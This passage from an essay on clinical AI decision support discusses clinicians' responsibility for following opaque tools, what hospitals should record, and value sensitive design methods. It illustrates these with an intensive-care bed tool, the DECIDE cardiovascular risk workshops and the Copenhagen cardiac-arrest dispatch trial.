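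His example is Susan, a recruiter who uses software to rank job applicants. She can't see exactly how it weighs experience against education or a commitment to diversity. If she accepts its ranking, the decision partly reflects values she has never endorsed, so it is less her own even if the ranking contains no mistakes. She has to know which values the ranking reflects and agree with them; it isn't enough that they happen to match hers.

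A hospital's alert threshold reflects a value judgement that a SHAP chart doesn't show. The chart could therefore give a nurse enough information to be blamed for following an alert, even though she didn't make the judgement behind it.

A nurse with seconds to act can meet Zeiser's standard by endorsing the tool's values in advance, since examining them at the bedside looks impossible. Resuscitation teams learn a protocol in training and follow it without debating each step, and their actions can still express values they accept. Similarly, a nurse who knows what the tool's threshold implies and agrees with it can be responsible for a decision she makes in five seconds.

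This doesn't work for an agency nurse on her first night, or for anyone who hasn't heard that the threshold changed last week. It also fails when the tool is a language model whose priorities vary from case to case, because the nurse has no stable set of priorities to endorse. In these situations the nurse is applying someone else's value judgement. The committee or company that made that judgement should have to justify it, and the nurse should answer for what she could see of the patient.

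Zeiser also suggests letting users adjust a tool's values. That might suit a specialist planning treatment with one patient, but on a ward it would make a patient's chance of an alert depend on who was on duty. Another option is a tool that describes the patient without making a recommendation, although Zeiser argues that even descriptions can carry values. For instance, the intensive-care tool doesn't propose which patient to move, but a screen that puts length of stay first directs attention to freeing beds.

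Clinicians' own snap judgements arguably also rest on values they couldn't state, so ownership of a decision is a matter of degree. Researchers could measure some of it. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), 35 physicians and advanced practice clinicians worked through 12 simulated emergencies, some without AI, some with AI information and some with both AI information and recommendations. In a similar experiment, researchers could ask participants afterwards which harm the advice had treated as worse, and whether they agreed.

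### What to record

For *It's still 100% on me*, Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 American physicians about a mock-up of a tool that recommends drugs and doses. The physicians already have to click through certain drug safety warnings in the record system, and those clicks become part of the medical documentation. They didn't know whether opening an AI's explanation would be documented too, and that uncertainty would lead them to avoid opening one.

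The same fear could stop them from correcting the tool. One physician wanted to improve its advice for patients with several illnesses but was unsure about ticking the feedback box in case a lawsuit followed, saying, "I don't know how this all goes down." Another would submit only text already in the medical notes. Yet most of the physicians felt an urgent need to report errors, because a colleague might act on the same bad advice. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) describes similar worries among ten physicians, but it appears to draw on some of the same interviews and so adds little independent support.

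Hospitals can reduce the uncertainty by telling staff which actions the software records and who can see those records. The record that helps answer an insurer's refusal would also help in court, as long as it includes the alert threshold. The software should save the record automatically, because nobody can reliably reconstruct what the screen showed once the developer has retrained the model.

Recording who opened an explanation is more questionable. If lawyers use an unopened explanation as evidence of carelessness, clinicians will learn to open every one without reading it. If lawyers use an opened one as evidence that the clinician knew about an error, some clinicians will leave explanations closed. A hospital that wants to know whether staff use explanations could study ward totals instead.

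Written reasons for overruling the tool can protect a clinician, but they take time. In the earlier example of two alert settings, the more sensitive one produced 180 false alerts per 1,000 patients and the other produced 45. If staff dismissed every false alert and spent 30 seconds recording each reason, they would spend 90 minutes under the first setting and about 23 under the second. Tired staff also have a reason to accept advice if rejecting it means writing a paragraph instead of clicking once.

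The hospital could limit this by asking for reasons only when the decision carries a serious risk, and by also asking about a sample of accepted recommendations. A short list of choices would often be enough, such as "reading out of date", "patient examined" and "no other bed". Managers might not welcome the last one, because it would record that a bed shortage influenced the decision, but leaving it out would make the coordinator look solely responsible.

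Clinicians could report a suspected fault in the model through the hospital's reporting channel for a patient safety organisation, and keep the facts of the patient's care in the medical record. A US law of 2005 protects some of the information that hospitals collect for these organisations from use in lawsuits, but the original medical record stays available to the court. The hospital shouldn't use this channel to hide what was on the screen, because the patient may need that evidence too. Under the new EU directive, a patient with a plausible claim can ask a court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and the court presumes a defect if the developer doesn't comply.

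## Values-based design methods and what they settled in practice

Values-based design methods deal with conflicts while developers can still change a tool's screen, data or purpose, whereas courts and regulators usually deal with them after the tool is built. The best known method is value sensitive design (VSD), which Batya Friedman and others have developed since the mid-1990s. Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, define a value as something important in people's lives, especially in ethical matters. Safety, privacy and fairness are examples. A value tension arises when a design that serves one value or group makes another worse off. Friedman and her colleagues advise designers to treat a tension as a limit on the range of workable designs rather than a choice between two sides, though they accept that supporting one value sometimes directly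 hinders another.

### Three kinds of investigation

Value sensitive design (VSD) combines three kinds of work, which designers repeat as they learn more. In conceptual investigations, they work out whom the technology affects and what the relevant values mean. In empirical investigations, they study those people through interviews, surveys, observation or experiments. In technical investigations, they examine how existing technology helps or hinders a value, or build something that supports it better.

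Friedman, Kahn and Borning, in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, illustrate all three with a project on cookies, the small files that websites store in a person's browser. They first defined informed consent. A website must disclose the likely benefits and harms, and the user must understand them, be capable of deciding, choose freely and have a clear chance to refuse. They then examined how two leading browsers had changed since 1995 and found that in 1999 a newly installed browser still accepted every cookie without telling the user. They built a sidebar that listed cookies as websites set them and let users click for more information. Testing it led them to add "minimal distraction" to their definition of consent, because people who face constant questions about minor risks may stop reading and accept a serious one out of habit.

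Hospital staff could respond to explanations in the same way. If the intensive-care tool opened a heatmap for every patient, coordinators might get used to closing it without reading it, even when it showed something wrong. The developers would probably discover this only by watching coordinators work with a prototype.

Friedman and colleagues also distinguish direct stakeholders, who use a technology, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it but rarely or never use it. The intensive-care tool's direct stakeholders are the coordinators and the assistant doctors who sometimes replace them. Its indirect stakeholders include the patient in the bed, the patient waiting for it, their relatives, the payer and the nurses on the ward that receives transferred patients. A team focused only on intensive care could easily forget those nurses, who have a sicker patient to look after when a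 transfer happens early. Friedman and colleagues suggest listing as many indirect groups as possible, then giving priority to those strongly affected and to large groups that are somewhat affected.

Designers can look for less obvious effects by writing a value scenario, a short story about what happens when many people use a technology for a long time. One for the intensive-care tool might follow a doctor who has used it since her first day and must choose whom to move on a night when the software is down. The story could prompt the hospital to have doctors practise without the tool, though it isn't evidence that they will lose the skill.

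Friedman and colleagues recommend that interviewers ask why someone holds a view, and then ask why again. In their example, an older person doesn't mind relatives knowing that visitors have come, but doesn't want them to know who the visitors are. Asking why a second time reveals that the person has a new friend they would rather keep private. Similarly, a doctor who asks for an explanation of a prediction may want to check it, learn from it or have something to show if a patient complains, and each reason could call for a different design.

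### From a value to a design requirement

Developers can't build patient safety into software without deciding what it means there. Delft Design for Values (2018) describes a method proposed by the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, in which engineers translate each value into norms and each norm into design requirements. Slides published by KNVI, a Dutch association of information professionals, separate two tasks in this translation. Conceptualisation clarifies what a value means in general, and specification makes it precise enough to guide decisions in a particular setting.

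For the intensive-care tool, one path might look like this:

- **Value:** patient safety.
- **Norm:** a coordinator should notice when a prediction relies on outdated information.
- **Requirement:** the screen shows when staff took each measurement and warns if the latest oxygen reading is more than two hours old.

The two-hour limit is a made-up example, and clinicians would have to choose the real one. A nurse might want one hour, while an engineer might reply that the record system sends new data only every four hours. They agree about safety and the norm, so they can concentrate on whether the hospital should pay for a faster data feed.

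Designers can also work backwards from an existing feature, such as the heatmap, by asking which value it is supposed to serve and whether it does.

People can also agree on a value's name but disagree about its meaning. Victor and Bélisle-Pipon (2024), in *Medical AI, Categories of Value Conflict, and Conflict Bypasses*, reviewed 115 papers and found 44 value conflicts, most often between accuracy and transparency. They distinguish conflicts within one person, between people or groups, and over definitions. For example, a coordinator may want an answer that is both fast and thorough. A manager who wants the bed may disagree with a patient who wants to stay. Two doctors who both want fairness may disagree about whether it means giving the bed to the sickest patient or making the tool equally accurate for every group. More interviews can clarify the doctors' disagreement but can't relieve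 the shortage of beds.

### Value dams and flows

VSD has a method for narrowing design options, called value dams and flows. Designers first remove any option that even a small share of stakeholders strongly object to (a dam). They then favour the remaining options that many people like (the flows). Friedman and colleagues report that projects have treated an option as a dam when roughly 7% to 10% of stakeholders strongly object, but say the right threshold is still an open question.

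One project applied the method to pacemakers and other implanted heart devices. Doctors may need wireless access to such a device in an emergency, but attackers must be kept out. The researchers showed patients models of possible solutions, including a bracelet printed with a password, a tattoo of the password as a barcode, and the same tattoo in ink visible only under ultraviolet light. They kept the models rough so that patients would see that the design could still change. They then eliminated the approaches that patients found objectionable. Some patients minded wearing a visible sign of their illness, and an engineer who considered only security might have missed how much this mattered to them.

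In an invented example, 40 people consider four options for the intensive-care tool. They are 24 clinicians, eight managers, six former patients or relatives, and two people from payers.

| Option | Strongly object | Find it appealing |
|---|---|---|
| Short summary, with the heatmap a click away | 1 (2.5%) | 29 (72.5%) |
| Full heatmap for every patient | 3 (7.5%) | 12 (30%) |
| Ranked list of patients to move | 9 (22.5%) | 15 (37.5%) |
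| Individual predictions shared with insurers | 14 (35%) | 2 (5%) |

The last two options are ruled out at either threshold, even though more people like the ranked list than the full heatmap. The full heatmap is ruled out at 7% but not at 10%. The short summary remains and has the most support, so the designers would develop it first.

The result depends heavily on whom the organisers invite. The two payers make up only 5% of the group, too few to block an option, but four clinicians are enough to block one. Counting objections within each group would give the payers more influence, but a single payer's objection would then count as half of the payer group. The percentages are therefore most useful for finding serious objections. The team still has to ask what each objection is and how badly the option would harm the people who raise it.

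### Tensions in the intensive-care tool

The table applies VSD to four tensions in the intensive-care tool. The design options are suggestions, and the tool's developers have not tested them.

| Tension | Who is on each side | Design option | What each side gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quick answer or one that staff can check | A coordinator with patients waiting; an assistant doctor who doubts the prediction | Layered explanation, with a short summary first and the heatmap on request | The coordinator reads more than one number; the assistant doctor has to open the detail |
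| A simple screen or a full record | Clinicians; inspectors and hospital reviewers | Separate views that use the same saved data | Clinicians accept that the software logs what it showed them; reviewers have to look beyond the bedside screen |
| Freeing the bed or keeping the patient | Managers and waiting patients; current patients and the ward that would receive them | Readmission risk beside predicted stay, with no ranked list | Managers free some beds later; current patients have no guarantee of staying |
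| Controlling costs or protecting care | Insurers; patients and clinicians | No use of individual predictions to limit paid days; insurers receive overall results | Insurers lose a cheap way to question long stays; the hospital shares results that may be unflattering |

A layered explanation suits what clinicians say they want, but staff may rarely open the second layer, so anything that could reverse the decision belongs in the first. A warning about an old oxygen reading should appear in the first layer, beside the predicted stay, while the 15-hour history can go in the second. The developers could test this by giving coordinators cases with outdated readings and counting how many of those readings they notice.

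In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) plan separate views by asking who needs an explanation, what that person needs explained and how to deliver it. Developers usually know a lot about the model and little about medicine, and doctors the reverse. Auditors know something about both, and patients often know little about either. For the intensive-care tool, an auditor might receive error rates by age group, and a relative a plain statement of why the team thinks the patient can move.

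Separate views can also give some people a less honest account than others. Dhar and colleagues warn that decisions about explanations are also decisions about who gets to understand a system. If the manager's screen shows that the unit is full but the letter to the relative covers only the patient's recovery, the relative won't know to ask whether the bed shortage influenced the move. The views can differ in detail and wording, but each should include any fact that affected the decision. Someone also has to update every view whenever the model changes, an expense that is easy to overlook.

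Designers can avoid some trade-offs, and Victor and Bélisle-Pipon describe two ways to do so. The first is to ask why people want a value and serve that purpose another way. If the hospital wants explanations mainly so that staff notice outdated data, an automatic check would probably detect such data better than a heatmap would. The second is to let users adjust the tool to their own values. This could work for the amount of detail on the screen, but not for deciding who gets a bed.

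The third tension is harder to avoid. The tool already leaves the choice of patient to a person, and showing readmission risk first might make that choice more careful. But when two patients need one bed, no screen design can meet both needs, so the hospital still has to decide which harm it is more willing to risk.

Ruling out a use of the system can protect people when adjusting that use would not. For example, the hospital and developer could agree never to give insurers individual patients' predictions, which insurers could use to challenge a long stay. A policy alone is weak protection because a new manager can change it. Friedman and colleagues recommend that systems that release information have a way to turn the release off, and that people can be confident it is off. Here, the developers could exclude predictions from the data sent to the billing system and let an outside auditor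 check the connection.

### DECIDE and the Guidance Ethics workshops

One of the better-documented applications to clinical decision support comes from the Netherlands, where researchers are developing DECIDE, a tool for general practitioners (GPs) to estimate cardiovascular risk in people under 50. A related project, DECIDE-VerA, examined the tool's ethics, legal position and design. Krom and Villalobos (2023) set out the plan in *Formative ethical analysis* before the workshops took place.

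The project used Guidance Ethics, in which stakeholders discuss one technology in one setting for about four hours. They first hear how the technology would work, then list the people it affects, its likely good and bad effects, and the values at stake. Finally, they propose changes to the technology, the rules and surroundings in which people use it, or users' behaviour. A group worried that risk scores could frighten patients might suggest a different display, a rule that GPs must discuss scores in person, or training for GPs in how to discuss them.

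*Combining guidance ethics and the capability approach* (Krom, van de Pavert and Villalobos-Quesada) reports the results of two workshops whose participants included designers, GPs, patients and their representatives, decision makers, ethicists, and experts in law and AI. For the second, the organisers took extra care to include people who have difficulty with reading, writing or numbers. This matters because people who struggle with percentages may be the most likely to misunderstand a risk tool.

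Participants discussed effects on doctors, patients, the doctor-patient relationship and the wider health system. They expected the tool to have a mostly negative effect on shared decision-making, which it was meant to support. One worry was that people at high risk would face stigma and feel ashamed. Another was that a call from the GP about a raised risk of heart attack or stroke would come as a shock. One participant said they would react by "panicking and thinking that I will die".

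The workshops gave the developers a detailed list of possible harms, but Krom and colleagues report no change to the tool. Part of the reason may be that DECIDE-VerA planned to recommend improvements, while a separate project was building the tool. Participants who expected mostly negative effects therefore had no power to stop or redesign it.

### A toolkit tried with four clinicians

*A tangible toolkit to uncover clinician's ethical values* (2024) describes a simpler method. Clinicians use physical materials to map the stages where they would interact with a decision support tool during an ordinary working day, then attach values and concerns to each stage. The researchers tried it with four clinicians, using a machine-learning model of cardiac risk as the example.

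Going through a doctor's day step by step probably brings out concerns that a general question about ethics would miss. A doctor may accept a risk score in principle but object to seeing it before she has met the patient. A designer can fix that by changing when the score appears.

The researchers conclude that the toolkit can encourage discussion of ethical issues in a specific setting. They do not report that the four clinicians decided anything about the cardiac model or that anyone changed it. Because only clinicians took part, the exercise also couldn't reveal conflicts with patients or managers. It seems best suited to preparing for a larger meeting, where the clinicians could explain at which points in the day their objections arise.

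### The Copenhagen cardiac-arrest system

Copenhagen's emergency medical services tested software that analyzes emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest. Every minute without resuscitation lowers the patient's chance of survival, so an earlier warning could save lives. The software is opaque, and dispatchers have only seconds to decide whether to believe an alert.

Blomberg and colleagues published a randomised trial of the system in 2021. Dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more cardiac arrests than dispatchers who received none, even though the software was good at detecting them. One possible reason is that dispatchers didn't trust the alerts enough to act on them. The trial didn't compare alerts with and without explanations, so it can't show whether explanations would have helped.

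Specialists in medicine, law, ethics and computer science also carried out an ethical assessment of the system with people who had helped develop it. Some of them then examined explainability more closely in *To explain or not to explain* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022). They considered what could increase dispatchers' trust if the system explained its alerts and if it did not. They expected trust to be difficult to win without explanations, but if the system provided them, the developers would have to show that they were valid and useful to a dispatcher during a call.

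Amann argued in 2020 that leaving out explanations threatened core values in medicine. The 2022 analysis is more cautious and concludes that the value of an explanation depends on whether it is technically possible, how well developers have validated it, how urgent the decision is, who uses the system and how much the system influences the decision. Developers would therefore have to assess each system separately. This is sensible advice, but it did not settle whether the Copenhagen service should add explanations.

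The case also shows why an ethical assessment needs an accompanying trial, because experts could agree that dispatchers need to trust the system and still be wrong about what would make them trust it. The next step would be to test a brief explanation, such as the words in the call that triggered the alert, and measure both recognition and delay.

### What reviews of the field have found

Long, Novak and Walsh (2024), in *Searching for Value Sensitive Design in Applied Health AI*, looked for value sensitive design in health AI studies from 2022 and 2023, including studies that used parts of the method without naming it. Only nine of the 819 publications they found qualified. Six of the nine mainly identified values, and only two went on to prototyping. Most concentrated on values that matter to individuals or to professional practice, such as trust and autonomy. Few considered organisational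 values, such as employees' well-being, or societal values, such as justice.

Nine is probably an undercount, because the search covered only one medical database and companies may do similar work without publishing it. But the pattern is a problem for a tool that allocates beds, because interviews about whether coordinators trust a prediction could miss whether the patients who lose their beds are disproportionately poor or old.

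One of the nine studies did lead to a decision about how to use the tool. Cagliero and colleagues consulted 17 patients, clinicians and designers about a model that predicts death, intended to identify patients who might want to discuss their future care. The researchers found five "collisions" between the groups' values, including disagreement about who should receive the prediction. The design team then decided to examine other ways of fitting the tool into clinical work, and to make clear that staff should use the prediction only to identify patients for these conversations. This was a modest form of refusing a use, because the team kept the model unchanged but ruled out a high predicted risk of death as a reason to withhold treatment.

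Cenci and colleagues involved a wider group from the start. Their 41 participants, who included people with dementia, relatives, volunteers and local officials, helped design a smartphone app that tracks location. The workshops dealt with the tension between a person's safety and privacy, and the participants' values guided the app's design. The study suggests that illness alone is a poor reason to leave patients out of the design process, although the app isn't a clinical decision support tool.

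Evans (2026) reviewed 32 publications on developing or evaluating data-driven decision support. Researchers widely accept that health professionals should take part, but Evans found limited guidance on how to involve them.

### The objection that VSD does not rank values

Value sensitive design (VSD) helps people identify what they disagree about, but it doesn't determine who is right. Krom and Villalobos describe the philosopher Naomi Jacobs's objections that VSD gives no ethical basis for trade-offs and that designers may treat whatever stakeholders value as what they ought to value. For example, if most people in a workshop wanted to give younger patients priority for beds, majority support alone would not make that fair.

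Jacobs's solution is to add an ethical theory. Her version, Capability Sensitive Design, uses Martha Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities that everyone needs for a life with dignity, such as bodily health and the ability to form and question one's own idea of a good life. A capability is a real freedom, so owning a device isn't enough to give someone a capability. In Jacobs's example, a fitness tracker does little for a woman who can run and lives near a park if her neighbourhood is unsafe for women on their own. On this view, a design that leaves some intended users below an acceptable level of a capability may be unjust, even if most stakeholders like it.

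Nussbaum's theory gives designers a reason to protect a minority that might be outvoted. It is less helpful when two patients need the same bed, because life and health are at stake for both. Krom and Villalobos also point out that Jacobs's reasons for adding a theory don't show that it must be Nussbaum's. Victor and Bélisle-Pipon add that people who reject a theory are unlikely to accept a trade-off based on it.

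Designers can gather evidence about what people would choose after learning the facts, as the citizens' juries on accuracy and explainability did. This represents stakeholders better, but informed people can still prefer something unfair. Combining this evidence with an ethical or legal minimum works better than using either alone. The minimum can rule out some options, such as a tool that discriminates by ethnicity, and stakeholders can choose among the rest. A named person or committee should then make the final trade-off and publish the reasons, so that those who lose out know whom to challenge.

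### The power of the organiser

Workshop organisers choose the participants, the questions and the wording of the summary. Jacobs objects that value sensitive design (VSD) can disguise the organisers' own views as those of stakeholders. According to Krom and Villalobos, Friedman and others acknowledged in 2021 that VSD projects had not directly addressed power.

For example, researchers analysed the transcripts of the DECIDE workshops using Nussbaum's capabilities, which no participant had explicitly mentioned. The discussions implicitly covered seven of the ten, though some of the results did not fit the theory. The researchers also used the theory to put some of the predicted harms "in perspective". For instance, a patient who panics after the GP's call might then make healthy changes that he had been putting off. This is possible, and the same participants may have thought of it, but a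 patient who described the panic as a harm might not agree that it could be useful.

As precautions, the organisers wrote down participants' views in front of them during the workshops, and recorded and transcribed the discussions. They could also send their interpretation back to the participants and publish any disagreement.

Friedman and colleagues suggest separating the values a project has formally agreed to support from those of its designers and those of its stakeholders. In a project to simulate land use and transport, the designers favoured environmental protection, but the project had promised to represent competing views evenly. They therefore held regular reviews to check that economic development and other concerns were treated fairly. A hospital could use similar reviews to check whether its wish to free up beds had become the main influence on the design of a safety tool.

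Rank within the hospital also matters, because a junior nurse might not criticise a tool in front of the director who bought it. Friedman and colleagues recommend letting less powerful people contribute with as little risk as possible. The hospital could hold separate meetings for nurses, collect anonymous objections and appoint an outside chair. These steps would make the nurse's objection harder to overlook, though they would not give her a vote on the purchase.

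### Missing patients and payers

Many projects invite the people who are easiest to reach, such as clinicians who work in the building. Patients in intensive care may be unconscious, and a payer may have no local office. When people can't take part, Friedman and colleagues recommend representatives from the same group or, failing that, advocates. Former intensive-care patients could describe what an early transfer was like, and relatives could explain what they needed to know. Patients who died after a transfer can't take part, so the team should also study their records.

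Recent heart projects have involved patients earlier and in larger numbers. The European Society of Cardiology reports that a project developing a heart failure risk tool engaged more than 200 stakeholders in its first two years. Clinicians and patients at five sites are now commenting on the first version, particularly its visual design. Their comments can improve the display, but what the model predicts is hard to change at this stage, so the earlier meetings may have mattered more.

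Payers appear less often in these projects. *Perceived Potential and Challenges of Supporting Coronary Artery Disease Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports on discussions with 12 people, including cardiologists, surgeons, patients, caregivers, health system administrators and industry representatives, about an AI tool for choosing between treatments for blocked heart arteries. It lists no payers among them. The standard list of participants for Guidance Ethics has no separate category for payers, although they could attend as managers or policymakers. Dhar and colleagues' four groups do not include them.

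Patients may speak less freely about expensive care in front of an insurer, which is a reasonable argument for keeping payers out of design meetings. But a payer that takes no part can still refuse to fund the tool or demand its predictions later. Meeting the payer separately would let the team hear its views without inhibiting the patients.

Inviting more people takes time and money. If 40 people each attend a four-hour workshop, that takes 160 hours of their time, not counting preparation or travel. A small hospital can't do this for every product it buys. It could hold full workshops only for tools that influence who receives care, and use another hospital's published results for simpler ones.

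### Keeping an agreement through purchase and updates

Even a good agreement may fail if the company's budget doesn't support it. *Values tensions and values tradeoffs in the development of healthcare artificial intelligence* (Tovmasyan, Weinstein and Mittelstadt, 2025) examines why developers might fail to act on their values. In its model, a developer's intention to be open about a tool's flaws depends on whether they believe in openness, how far they have made that value their own, what colleagues consider normal, how often they hear about openness at work, how much control they think they have, and whether openness conflicts with profit.

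In a survey of 185 healthcare AI developers, those who held the values more strongly, and who worked where colleagues and frequent messages supported them, had stronger intentions to act on them. Intentions were weaker among developers who felt they had little control or saw a conflict between values. For example, an engineer might find that the intensive-care model underestimates how long patients with kidney disease will stay. Disclosing this could mean expensive retraining and lost sales, so the engineer may stay silent if managers talk only about the launch date.

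The survey measured intentions, which people don't always act on. It also can't establish that workplace messages make developers more open, since companies that send such messages may hire people who already agree with them. Still, the results suggest that a design workshop needs someone with authority over the budget, because an engineer who agrees with the patients may be unable to delay the product.

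The hospital can also undo an agreement if its purchasing department chooses the cheapest bid, switches on a ranked list that the workshop rejected, or accepts an update that moves the data warning to a second screen. Villalobos-Quesada, de Graaf and colleagues (2025), in *Conformity between values and EU legal requirements*, found that the EU's AI Act supports some of the values that stakeholders had expressed about DECIDE, mainly human oversight, transparency and fairness. That support is only partial because the Act is a product safety law, so they propose that GPs use contracts to cover more of what it leaves out.

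A contract for the intensive-care tool could make the design requirements conditions of payment. Before accepting the software, the hospital would check that an old oxygen reading triggers a warning and that no individual prediction reaches the billing system. The vendor would have to announce any update that changed either feature, and the hospital could then repeat the test. A requirement to show "respect for patients" would be much harder to enforce, because the hospital and the vendor could disagree about whether the vendor had broken it.

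Some promises depend on the hospital rather than the vendor. Friedman and colleagues describe a software company that wanted staff to share knowledge through a new system without risking their reputations. The designers considered anonymous posts, while managers considered how contributions should count in annual performance reviews. Similarly, a hospital's software could store the reasons coordinators give for overruling the tool, while a staff policy bars managers from using those reasons in appraisals.

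New tensions will also appear after launch, so Friedman and colleagues advise building systems that developers can change. The hospital could reconvene the stakeholders after a major update or a serious incident to reconsider what they had agreed. It would need to secure the right to further changes before signing the contract, while the vendor still wants the sale. A single GP practice has little chance of getting such terms from a large company, so practices would probably have to negotiate as a group.
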